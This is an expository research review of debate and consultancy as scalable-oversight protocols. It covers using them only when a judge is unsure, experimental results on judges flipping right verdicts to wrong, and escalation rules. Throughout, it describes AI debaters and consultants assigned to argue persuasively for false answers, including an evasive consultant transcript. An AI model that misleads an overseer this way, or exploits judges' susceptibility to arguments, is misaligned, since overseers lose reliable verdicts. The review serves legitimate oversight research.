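# Using debate and consultancy only when the judge is unsure

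## What does it mean to call on debate or consultancy only when a judge is unsure?

Debate and consultancy are procedures for helping a judge assess answers from a more capable AI system. The judge gives the verdict and is either a person or a weaker model standing in for one. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. Both are methods of scalable oversight, which aims to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare it with.

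The problem already arises in ordinary training, where developers tune language models on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who cannot tell a true answer from a false one rewards whichever sounds better. The problem persists after release. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and that this exchange has the structure of a consultancy even if nobody designed it as one.

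Most experiments use an oversight protocol, such as debate or consultancy, on every question. With selective invocation, the judge answers alone when confident and uses the protocol only when unsure.

### One question, three procedures

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about technologies that few people know well. One question pairs the true statement that American policy toward supersonic aviation in the 1970s constrained an existing market with the false statement that it supported exploratory research. A judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will lean toward the false statement.

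In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two statements, and picks one statement. Carro and colleagues also ask the judge for a confidence from 0 to 100. When the task is to assess an answer another system has already given, the equivalent is for the judge to see only the question and that answer, without any argument.

Consultancy adds an advocate, the consultant, which argues for an answer the experimenters assign. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which language models act as both consultant and judge. The judge is told that the consultant may be defending either the correct or the incorrect answer, and is instructed to ask a probing question each round. It sees the consultant's arguments but not its private reasoning, and chooses an answer after three rounds. If the consultant were assigned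 the false statement, it might open by describing the 1970s as a decade of feasibility studies, and the judge might ask whether any airline ever sold tickets for a supersonic flight.

In one of the transcripts that Kenton and colleagues print, the consultant had to defend the claim that an AI program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant retreated to a vaguer claim about the 1990s. The judge pressed again and based the verdict on the consultant's evasion.

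In a debate on the aviation question, the judge would read an opening argument from each debater, written without seeing the other's. In later rounds, each debater can read the transcript and attack what the other wrote. The defender of the true statement could answer the point about feasibility studies by citing the 2000 accident involving a commercial supersonic flight. The judge would then see an objection it might not have thought to ask about.

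How much the judge takes part varies. Kenton and colleagues give the judge a finished transcript. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, human judges commented between rounds, gave a probability for each answer each time, and chose when to stop. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times they extended the session, so another round was worth having only if they expected it to raise the first term by more than 0.05. These judges could decide how long a debate lasted, but not whether to hold one.

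### Easy and hard cases in one stream

A mixed workload is a stream of cases, some of which the judge can settle alone and some of which it can't. Almost all practical workloads are mixed, because questions come from users or from a model's ordinary output and nobody sorts them by difficulty beforehand. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verdicts a judge can read directly from the text, such as whether a supplied passage supports an answer, from verdicts it must derive, such as whether a mathematical solution is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) drew 1,918 sentences from a realistic distribution of answers by Google's Gemini models and had an AI system check each for factual accuracy. The checker's confidence was above 0.62, on a scale that ends at 1, for about 85% of the sentences. High confidence does not prove that a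 case is easy, but one would expect everyday material to produce mostly confident verdicts.

Debate experiments seldom use such material, because a researcher who wants to know whether debate can help needs questions on which the judge needs help. Michael and colleagues took reading-comprehension questions that most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, and hid the story from the judge. In 91% of their debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) kept only questions on which two expert models disagreed from the start. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose the hardest datasets they could find with answers a program can check.

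When a judge starts near even odds, an experiment cannot measure how often arguments talk judges out of well-founded verdicts, because the judge doesn't have one yet. When the source text is hidden from the judge, the debaters supply facts the judge lacks, so a gain may come from those facts rather than from better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues separate these two effects by hiding an article from the judge in some tasks and showing the judge and debaters the same material in others. The second kind of task is closer to a case where the judge can tell whether an answer is right just by looking at it.

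### Why not run the protocol every time?

The plainer reason to be selective is to save computation and human attention. A direct answer from a language model takes one call, while the debate format that *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses as a comparison takes six, from three models over two rounds. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with people, sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which someone had to read and respond to. That effort is wasted on a question the judge would have answered correctly in seconds.

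The other reason is accuracy. A judge's first answer on an easy case is usually right, so arguments have more room to mislead the judge than to correct it. Eo and colleagues give this as a motive for their scheme alongside expense, since needless discussion can spread one model's mistake to others. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), which has models debate how one argument relates to another, argues that discussion is useful when the first prediction is uncertain but can otherwise make a very unlikely answer seem credible.

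Average accuracy can obscure the harm debate does on easy cases. In an invented example, a judge working alone gets 76 of 80 easy cases and 10 of 20 hard ones right, for a total of 86 out of 100. Using debate on every case raises the hard score to 14 but lowers the easy score to 73, so the total is 87 and debate looks nearly useless. Using debate only on the hard cases brings the total to 90.

Either reason is enough on its own to justify rationing a protocol. Rationing would make sense for a harmless protocol that took a lot of computation or expert time, and also for one that took almost none but made judges less accurate on easy cases. The right amount of rationing can also differ between the two reasons, because a small expected gain in accuracy may justify debate when it takes little computation but not when a specialist has to read the transcript.

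### The scheme in order

Selective invocation puts a fork between the judge's first verdict and the protocol. On the aviation question it would run like this:

1. The judge answers directly and picks, say, the false statement about exploratory research.
2. The scheme takes a routing signal, some measure of how doubtful that verdict is. Here it is the judge's stated confidence, 55 out of 100.
3. It compares the signal with a threshold fixed beforehand, for instance 75.
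4. If the signal is above the threshold, the scheme accepts the verdict. Otherwise it escalates the case, which means sending it on to a protocol, a stronger judge or a person. At 55 the aviation question goes to debate.
5. An accepted verdict stands as final. For an escalated case, the verdict given after the protocol replaces the first one.

Raising the threshold escalates more cases and lowers coverage, the share of verdicts accepted at the first step. The familiar procedures are the two extremes. The judge answers every case directly if the threshold is below every possible signal, and uses the protocol on every case if no signal can exceed the threshold. The choice of a threshold between these extremes depends on what the protocol gains and loses at each level of confidence.

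The order of the steps matters because the decision to escalate has to rest on what is known before anyone argues. This order also creates the scheme's main weakness, which is that no protocol used after escalation can correct the judge's confident errors. If the judge had picked the false statement with a confidence of 90, the case would never have reached the debaters. The number of such errors depends on how well the judge's confidence tracks correctness.

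In the study by Carro and colleagues, every judge gave a first answer and a confidence level, saw the protocol regardless of their confidence, and then answered again. These data can still be used to study selectivity, because one can work out afterwards which cases a given confidence threshold would have escalated and what the outcomes would have been.

The last step also differs between schemes. In Carro and colleagues' scheme, the original judge either keeps or changes its verdict. Li and colleagues instead have a stronger judge decide the uncertain case afresh, without debate, and its verdict replaces the first. This is easier to arrange, but it assumes there is a stronger judge that one already trusts, and researchers turned to debate because they lacked such a judge.

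Machine learning had methods for deciding when to rely on a model's own answer long before language models were used as judges. In classification with a reject option, also called selective classification, a classifier withholds its prediction on the inputs where it is least certain, so it makes fewer errors but covers fewer inputs. In learning to defer, a system decides case by case whether to predict by itself or hand over to a person, depending on how reliable each is likely to be.

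### Whose uncertainty triggers escalation

In the example, a case goes on to debate or consultancy when the judge itself is unsure. Li and colleagues do this with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each permitted label but no written reasoning. They take the largest probability as JEV's confidence, which ranges from 0.5 to 1 when there are two possible answers. Eo and colleagues average the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of its answer, or ask the model to state its confidence when those probabilities are unavailable. Both methods measure confidence with little extra computation beyond the first verdict.

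Jain and colleagues combine an AI rater with human raters and use the AI's uncertainty to decide which of them rates each sentence. Their system checks a sentence 50 times, discards badly formatted outputs and takes the most common rating. Its confidence is the share of the remaining outputs that agree with that rating. If the confidence is above a threshold, the AI's rating stands, and if it is below, people rate the sentence. The system doesn't measure how sure the people are, so they may never see a confidently rated sentence whose mistake they would have spotted, and they may have to rate a sentence they are just as unsure about as the AI.

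Disagreement among repeated answers can also serve as the trigger, so no one has to state a confidence. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) samples three answers from one model and measures their spread by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples giving answer i. Three identical answers give 0, a two-to-one split about 0.92, and three different answers about 1.58. The paper's rule calls for debate when H exceeds 1, which happens only when all three answers differ. This method requires three model calls before any debate begins, and it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time.

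Both designs measure confidence by counting agreement among samples, but they differ in who decides when confidence is low. In the scheme of Hu and colleagues, the unsure model is also the one that decides, so its doubt is evidence that the decision may be wrong. In the design of Jain and colleagues, a person takes over from the unsure AI rater. The rater's doubt is not direct evidence that the person will do better, so that has to be checked separately.

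### Three things called debate

The word "debate" covers at least three different procedures in this literature. Irving, Michael, Kenton and Carro use it to mean a contest before a weaker judge, usually with assigned sides. Elasky and colleagues assign sides less strictly. One model proposes an answer and a critic may agree or disagree with it, but the judge still gives the verdict.

Eo and colleagues use "debate" for a different procedure, in which three models answer the same question, read one another's answers and confidence scores, and revise. A majority vote or an additional model then decides the final answer. Hu and colleagues use two models that criticise and revise, followed by a moderator. Both methods aim to get a better answer from models of roughly equal standing, and neither requires a weaker overseer.

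In the "AI Debate" condition of Jain and colleagues, a human rater sees two AI reports on the same sentence, one concluding that it is accurate and the other that it is not. Each report includes search results, evidence and reasoning. The reports do not respond to each other, and Jain and colleagues compare this to a single simultaneous round of debate.

A result about one of these procedures may not hold for another, as easy cases show. Three competent models discussing an easy question will mostly agree at once, so they have little reason to go wrong. In a debate on the same question with assigned sides, one debater has to make the most persuasive case it can for a wrong answer that nobody would otherwise have defended. Two opposed reports create the same pressure and give the honest side no chance to reply, although the reader can follow up the evidence independently. So evidence that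 selective discussion among peers protects easy cases is only indirect evidence about a weaker judge facing two advocates.

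## Do debate and consultancy make easy cases worse, and is that ever acceptable?

Debate and consultancy make some judges worse on questions that those judges can mostly answer alone, while other judges lose almost nothing from reading the same arguments. Carro and colleagues measured this most directly by recording each judge's verdict before and after the protocol, which makes it possible to count harmful flips (right to wrong) separately from helpful flips (wrong to right).

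### Language models that mostly knew the answer already

Carro and colleagues used one strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the consultant and as both debaters, and had other models judge. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges read every debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped, so each judge gave about 200 verdicts on 100 questions. In some runs the researchers told the judge to hold a particular belief about the technology, but they didn't do this in the runs that matter most here. The questions concern real technologies, and the commercial models among the judges had probably learned the facts in training, since they picked the true statement 84 to 93% of the time unaided. For these judges, the questions were a mix of easy and hard cases, most of them easy.

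The flips below are counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Judge and protocol | Right alone | Right afterwards | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 22 of 162 right verdicts | 7 of 30 wrong verdicts |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
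| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |

Claude Sonnet 4's loss under consultancy is statistically significant (p = .041 after correction for multiple tests), while its loss under debate is not (p = .068). But the two losses are close in size, and its final accuracy did not differ reliably between the protocols, so these results don't justify calling debate the safe option for this judge. GPT-5.2's gain is significant (p = .044). Chance could explain the changes for the other three judges.

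Adding up the debate rows gives a rough picture of what debate does to a stream of mostly easy cases. The five judges lost 41 of 865 right verdicts and corrected 42 of 115 wrong ones. A wrong verdict was thus nearly eight times as likely to change as a right one, and the net gain was still a single case in 980, because there were so many more right verdicts to lose. (The five judges read debates on the same questions, so these are not 980 independent trials.)

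Let p be the share of cases the judge gets right alone, h the share of those right verdicts that the protocol makes wrong, and g the share of wrong verdicts that it corrects. Accuracy changes by (1 − p)g − ph. A judge who starts at 50% improves whenever g is larger than h, but one who starts at 85% improves only if g is more than 5.7 times h. Claude Sonnet 4 under debate had an h of about 10% and a g of about 18%. Those rates lowered its accuracy by six points on these questions, but would have raised it on questions it found hard.

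Starting accuracy does not fully explain these losses, though. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 began at almost the same accuracy and judged the same debates, yet Claude Sonnet 4 lost 17 right verdicts and GPT-5.2 lost two. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.2 result, since GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so should have gained less.

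Small open models did worse. Debate lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68.2% to 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, which is below chance. Only Gemma's loss is statistically significant, and much of it comes from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's figures were 83.3% and 42.4%, so debate would have looked helpful for Llama if the true side had always gone first, and very harmful if it had always gone second.

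Kenton and colleagues found the same unevenness two years earlier, when they compared debate with direct answering across nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. On questions where judge and debaters saw the same material, debate lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy (p = .037) and made no reliable difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's. When only the debaters could see a source article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article worked better still. Kenton and colleagues suspected that developers tune models to answer questions directly, which leaves them unpractised at judging debates. All these models are obsolete. The study also compared averages from separate runs, so its data can't be used to count the correct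 verdicts that debate overturned.

### People judging claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge claims about the disease. In each session, a participant gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then gave a second verdict. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and could cite reference material. Across 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while across 448 consultancy sessions it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

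Consultancy changed many verdicts in both directions, which the average does not show. When the consultant argued against their verdict, participants kept a right one in only 49.3% of sessions, while 74.7% changed a wrong one. Participants were therefore more open to true arguments than to false ones, but consultancy still brought no gain because they started with more right verdicts than wrong ones.

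Rahman and colleagues report flips and final accuracy by initial confidence, which lets us estimate each group's initial accuracy. Among participants who started with a confidence of 70 or more, debate barely changed accuracy (from about 70% to 70.7%), while consultancy lowered it by about five points, from about 68% to 63.4%. Participants who started with a confidence below 40 gained about 20 points from debate. The results for confident participants aren't evidence about easy cases, because these participants were initially wrong about three times in ten. The researchers chose claims on which people hold strong and conflicting opinions.

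### What a critic has to offer

Elasky and colleagues tested a more cooperative form of debate, in which the critic can agree with the proposed solution. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

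In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Reviews of the transcripts found such checking in 91 to 100% of the judges' correct verdicts in debates. In the two failed pairs, the judges checked less when there was a critic. For example, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's view instead.

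However, debate can beat consultancy without beating direct answering. In a June 2026 update that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports the scores side by side, including those for direct answering, where the judge sees only the problem and the proposed solution. The scores are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for right solutions with the F1 for wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

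| Judge and task | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

On mathematics, all three judges did worse with consultancy than alone. Debate appears to help gpt-oss-20B only because it avoids that damage, and Qwen3-4B did better alone than with either protocol. A developer who compares debate only with consultancy would miss this.

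A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 favours whichever protocol splits the judge's verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy, on which debate still beat consultancy by about 11 points on the puzzles for both pairs tested and by 7.6 points on code for the stronger Qwen pair. They concede, however, that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall on code was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and they suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's verdict without checking it. Part of the drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since a critic tends to err on hard ones. But a judge that follows the critic will get a case wrong whenever the critic does, even if the judge could have settled it alone.

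### Why free information should not hurt

From the standpoint of decision theory, these losses should not occur. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, that a person who can look at evidence for nothing should expect to decide at least as well after looking as before. Suppose a judge must choose a verdict v, and let U(v) be how good the judge expects that verdict to be. Without a debate, the best the judge can do is max U(v). After a debate with transcript e, the judge can choose the verdict with the highest U(v | e). For every possible transcript, that choice is at least as good, given what the judge now knows, as the verdict the judge would have given anyway. Averaging over transcripts gives

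E[max U(v | e)] ≥ max E[U(v | e)] = max U(v).

The two sides are equal when no transcript would change the verdict. In that case the debate was useless but did no harm.

David Blackwell had proved a broader theorem in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, exactly when someone could reproduce the second by discarding or scrambling parts of the first. A judge who has both a first impression and a transcript can recover the first impression by ignoring the transcript.

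To get this benefit, the judge has to weigh the debate's result against their initial confidence. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of answer A, debates favour the right side 80% of the time, and this debate favours B. A judge who updates correctly gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%, and keeps the original verdict. Over many such cases, this judge stays at 90% accuracy, while one who sides with the winner of every debate drops to 80%. If the first judge had been only 60% sure, the same debate would have lowered A to 27%, and the judge should have switched to B.

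Real judges don't meet several of this argument's assumptions. The judge in the example needs to know how often the wrong side looks better, but few judges have any record of how often a model like Claude Opus 4.5 can make a falsehood look good. A judge who knew strategic debaters' habits would discount what they say, so such debaters aren't a problem in themselves. But a judge who doesn't know those habits may treat a debate that is 80% reliable as nearly infallible.

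The judge's confidence also has to be accurate, because Good's result concerns what the judge expects based on their own probabilities. A judge who is right 90% of the time but reports being 60% sure will switch whenever the debate in the example supports the other answer. Their accuracy will then fall to 80%, even though they update perfectly from the mistaken 60%.

Other failures are cruder. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders, so the order of the arguments carried no information about the truth, yet Gemma's accuracy varied by 40 points depending on the order. No prior beliefs about the subject could justify updating on it. Reading a transcript also takes attention, so a person with a fixed amount of attention may read it instead of rereading the question.

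The theorem is still a useful standard. If a judge's accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the judge has misused the arguments or misjudged its own reliability. One remedy is to withhold the arguments in cases where that tends to happen.

### Three meanings of "never worse"

There are two reasons to want an oversight protocol never to make easy cases worse. The first is that the judge already had the right answer and could have ignored the arguments. The second is that easy cases are the ones where overseers can check the protocol's results. If debaters can talk a judge out of a plainly correct answer, there is less reason to trust the judge's verdict when nobody can check it. But the requirement can mean at least three things, some harder to meet than others.

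The strictest form of the rule is that no single case may come out worse, so one harmful flip breaks it. Even an ideal judge can't promise this. Suppose the judge is again 90% sure, but debates now favour the right side 95% of the time. A judge who updates correctly will side with whichever answer the debate favours, which raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. Out of 100 cases, this produces an average of 9.5 helpful flips and 4.5 harmful ones. A judge who refused to risk any harmful flip would have to ignore every debate and lose the five-point gain in accuracy.

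Testing also cannot establish that a protocol meets this standard. Gemini 3 Flash lost none of its 184 right verdicts. Even if the verdicts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true loss rate of about 1.6%, and they are not fully independent because most questions appear twice.

A weaker requirement is that accuracy not fall on average within any band of the judge's initial confidence, say below 40, 40 to 70 and above 70. Harmful flips are allowed if there are at least as many helpful flips in the same band. The value-of-information argument supports this version, because Good's inequality holds at every starting level of confidence. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate roughly met this standard for the most confident participants, and consultancy missed it by about five points. The bands have to be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise a critic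 can always divide them finely enough to find one in which accuracy fell by chance.

The loosest standard is that accuracy over the whole workload must not fall. A protocol can then make easy cases worse if it improves hard ones enough to compensate, which depends partly on the mix of cases. Suppose debate lowers accuracy by three percentage points on easy cases and raises it by twenty on hard ones. Overall accuracy stays the same if about 13% of cases are hard, and rises if more are. The same debates and judge would therefore meet the standard for a research team with many hard questions but not for a customer service desk with very few.

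A protocol that makes no case worse also doesn't lower accuracy in any confidence band, and one that doesn't lower accuracy in any band doesn't lower it overall, but neither holds in reverse. The band standard is the most useful of the three for deciding when to use a protocol. If a protocol lowers accuracy among confident verdicts, the overseer can answer those cases directly, which by definition leaves accuracy in that band unchanged. If it raises accuracy in every band, any reason to use it selectively must come from the time and computation it takes.

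### Defining an easy case

To tell whether debate or consultancy makes easy cases worse, we need to know which cases are easy. Defining them as the cases the judge answered correctly alone biases the result against any protocol, because accuracy on those cases starts at 100% and cannot rise. Suppose a judge is confident on 100 cases and answers 90 of them correctly alone. The protocol then changes four correct answers to wrong ones and six wrong answers to correct ones, so accuracy across the 100 cases rises from 90% to 92%. Accuracy on the 90 cases the judge had right falls from 100% to 95.6%, while accuracy on the ten the judge had wrong rises from 0%, where it could not fall, to 60%. Someone could report the drop as proof that debate ruins easy cases and the rise to 60% as proof that it rescues hard ones, but neither figure shows whether the protocol helped or harmed the judge's confident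 cases as a whole.

Flips can occur even without a protocol. Imagine a judge who has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on any attempt, and who answers them all twice with nothing in between. On average, 90 first answers are right. Nine of those become wrong the second time, and nine of the ten wrong answers become right. Accuracy on the cases first answered correctly has therefore fallen from 100% to 90%. Carro and colleagues ran the commercial judges at temperature zero, which removes most of this randomness, but used default settings for the open models. People's answers vary too. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants abandoned about 10% of their right verdicts in sessions where the consultant had argued for the verdict they already held. A test of a protocol therefore needs a comparison group that answers twice without it.

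Researchers need a way to sort cases that doesn't rely on the same verdicts they want to measure. One option is to sort by task, using Li and colleagues' distinction between verdicts a judge can read off the text and verdicts it must derive, since this can be drawn before anyone answers. Another is to have the judge answer each question ten times alone, then use the first five answers to sort the questions and the other five to measure direct answering. On questions it got right in all five sorting attempts, the judge will usually score a little below 100% in the remaining five, which gives a fair baseline for the protocol to match. With human judges, one group could do the sorting and another could take part in the debates, so that nobody has to answer the same question repeatedly.

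Elasky and colleagues use a related measure of difficulty, the share of problems a model solves alone. For the judges, this share ranged from 12.5% for Gemini 3 Flash on the puzzles to 65.2% for Qwen3.5-35B on code. They report it only for whole sets of problems, so it can't separate easy questions from hard ones within a set. It also measures how hard it is to produce an answer, and judging one is often easier. The debater models solved 60 to 74% of problems but classified 76 to 91% of proposed solutions correctly.

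Cases can also be sorted into easy and hard by the judge's background knowledge. In some runs, Carro and colleagues told the judge what to believe about each technology, giving half the judges a true general belief and half a false one. A true belief makes the specific question easier, and it does not depend on the judge's first verdict. With true beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% under consultancy but rose slightly under debate, from 91.4% to 93.4%. GPT-5.2's rose from 86.4% to 99.5% under debate. By this measure, consultancy made easy cases worse and debate did not. Debate did lower accuracy among judges with false beliefs, from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. This evidence is only suggestive, because the prompt asked judges both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds for good reasons, and some of the change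 in accuracy may reflect how a model reconciles those two instructions.

The judge's confidence before the protocol starts is the most practical of these measures because a scheme can record it for each new case without knowing the answer. However, it only shows which cases look easy to the judge, and among the most confident participants in the COVID-19 study, it was a poor guide to which cases were easy.

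### When a loss is worth accepting

The most common reason to accept worse results on easy cases is a larger gain on hard ones. In the previous section's invented stream of 100 cases, that reason would justify debating every case only if the overseer could not tell easy cases from hard ones. A larger gain on hard cases therefore justifies only the losses on easy ones that the overseer can't avoid by sorting the cases.

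A better reason is that approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one may have very different consequences. This difference can justify a drop in accuracy even where the overseer can sort cases perfectly. Elasky and colleagues argue that, in training, rewarding a flawed answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas failing to reward a good one only misses a chance to teach it. In their three successful pairs, debate cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and hardly changed the rate at which they rejected right ones.

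In one set of comparisons by Kenton and colleagues, the AI argued for whichever answer it had picked as correct, either as a lone consultant or against an opposing debater. Judges did slightly worse with the opponent present when the AI's answer was right, but much better when it was wrong. On the questions where everyone saw the same material, the AI's answer was right 84% of the time, so debate had to gain 5.25 points of accuracy on wrong answers to make up for each point lost on right ones. The two effects roughly cancelled for the strongest judge, and weaker judges were less accurate overall in the debates. If approving a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a gain of about one point on wrong answers is enough to make up for each point lost on right ones, and debate may be clearly preferable even when it lowers overall accuracy.

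The same reasoning can justify a loss of accuracy when the judge is already confident. Suppose that in 100 cases where the judge is confident an answer is right, debate leads the judge to reject six good answers and catch three bad ones. Accuracy falls by three points. If accepting a bad answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the debates prevent 30 units of harm and cause six. An overseer should decide on these weights before seeing the results, because weights chosen afterward can make almost any loss of accuracy look acceptable.

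More scepticism isn't always better. If a specialist has to redo the work each time an answer is rejected, a protocol that raises doubts about sound routine answers can use up the time it was supposed to save. Training could be a reason to hold debates even on cases that don't benefit from them, if the prospect of an opponent makes a model less likely to give bad answers.

A small average loss may also hide a larger loss for one group. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, consultancy lowered participants' overall accuracy by little more than a point, but accuracy fell by about 7.5 points among people with mainstream views and rose by five among sceptics. If each group had been reviewing answers for its own community, the mainstream community would have received less accurate reviews.

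## How should a routing rule decide which cases get the protocol?

A routing rule has to decide, before anyone argues, whether a protocol is likely to improve the verdict enough to be worth using. The judge's uncertainty alone is not enough to decide this, because a judge can be very unsure about a question and stay just as unsure after a debate, or be fairly confident when a single quotation would rightly change its mind.

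### What selective invocation gains

When a scheme accepts the judge's first verdict, the outcome is the same as under direct answering, so any difference in accuracy comes from the escalated cases. Let s be the share of cases the scheme escalates, D the accuracy of direct answering on those cases, and P the protocol's accuracy on the same cases. Then

gain over direct answering = s(P − D).

A case where both procedures are right, or both are wrong, adds nothing to P − D. Each helpful flip adds one right verdict and each harmful flip removes one, so the gain is the number of helpful flips minus the number of harmful flips, divided by the number of cases in the whole workload.

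In a hypothetical workload of 1,000 cases, the judge is confident on 700 and uncertain on 300. On the confident cases, direct answering is right 95% of the time and debate 90%. On the uncertain cases, direct answering is right 55% of the time and debate 70%.

| Policy | Right on 700 confident cases | Right on 300 uncertain cases | Accuracy | Debates held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 665 | 165 | 83.0% | 0 |
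| Always debate | 630 | 210 | 84.0% | 1,000 |
| Debate 300 cases at random | 654.5 | 178.5 | 83.3% | 300 |
| Debate the uncertain cases | 665 | 210 | 87.5% | 300 |

Debating only the uncertain 30% of cases gains 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points over answering every case directly. It also beats debating every case by 3.5 points, because it avoids a five-point loss on the other 70%.

If the routing signal is uninformative, the scheme is equivalent to the random policy. A random 300 cases would include about 210 confident ones, on which debate would lose 10.5 correct verdicts, and 90 uncertain ones, on which it would gain 13.5. The net gain would be three correct verdicts, compared with 45 if all 300 debates went to uncertain cases. A mediocre signal would produce a gain between these two. If 180 of the 300 escalated cases were truly uncertain, accuracy would be 85.1%.

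The rule leaves the 35 confident errors uncorrected, and these make up more than a quarter of the 125 errors that remain. Even if the protocol got every uncertain case right, accuracy would be 96.5%. Debating the confident cases as well would correct some of these errors but overturn more right verdicts. For example, debate might correct 14 of the 35 errors and overturn 49 of the 665 right verdicts, which gives the net loss of 35 right verdicts in the table.

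Suppose that on the uncertain cases debate corrects 63 verdicts and spoils 18. An oracle router is a hypothetical router that always picks a procedure that gets the case right, if there is one. It would get all 77 helpful flips and none of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 90.7%. Better routing could therefore add at most 3.2 points to the selective scheme's accuracy. Any further improvement would have to come from a better judge or protocol.

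The formula also matches a real result. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those sentences, the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote for that 14.6% of the workload should therefore raise overall accuracy by 1.6 points, and accuracy did rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. Over all 1,918 sentences, the human majority was right only 80.6% of the time, so a comparison of overall averages alone would have suggested that human raters had nothing to add.

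### The escalation rule

Now let x be the value of the routing signal for a case, and let D(x) and P(x) be the accuracy of direct answering and of the protocol among cases with that value. Running the protocol costs c, in the same units as accuracy. If a wrong verdict does $40 of damage and a debate takes $2 of computation and reading time, then c is 0.05. The rule is to escalate when

P(x) − D(x) > c.

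Answering a case directly has an expected loss of 1 − D(x), and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − P(x) + c. The choice on one case doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the smaller expected loss for each case gives the smallest expected total.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this rule for cascades, in which one classifier passes some of its inputs to another that uses more compute. They also show that, under mild conditions, a cap on the number of escalations leads to the same rule. An overseer who can run debates on at most 20% of cases can rank cases by expected gain and debate them from the top down, stopping at the 20% limit or when the expected gain reaches zero. The expected gain of the last case debated then serves as c.

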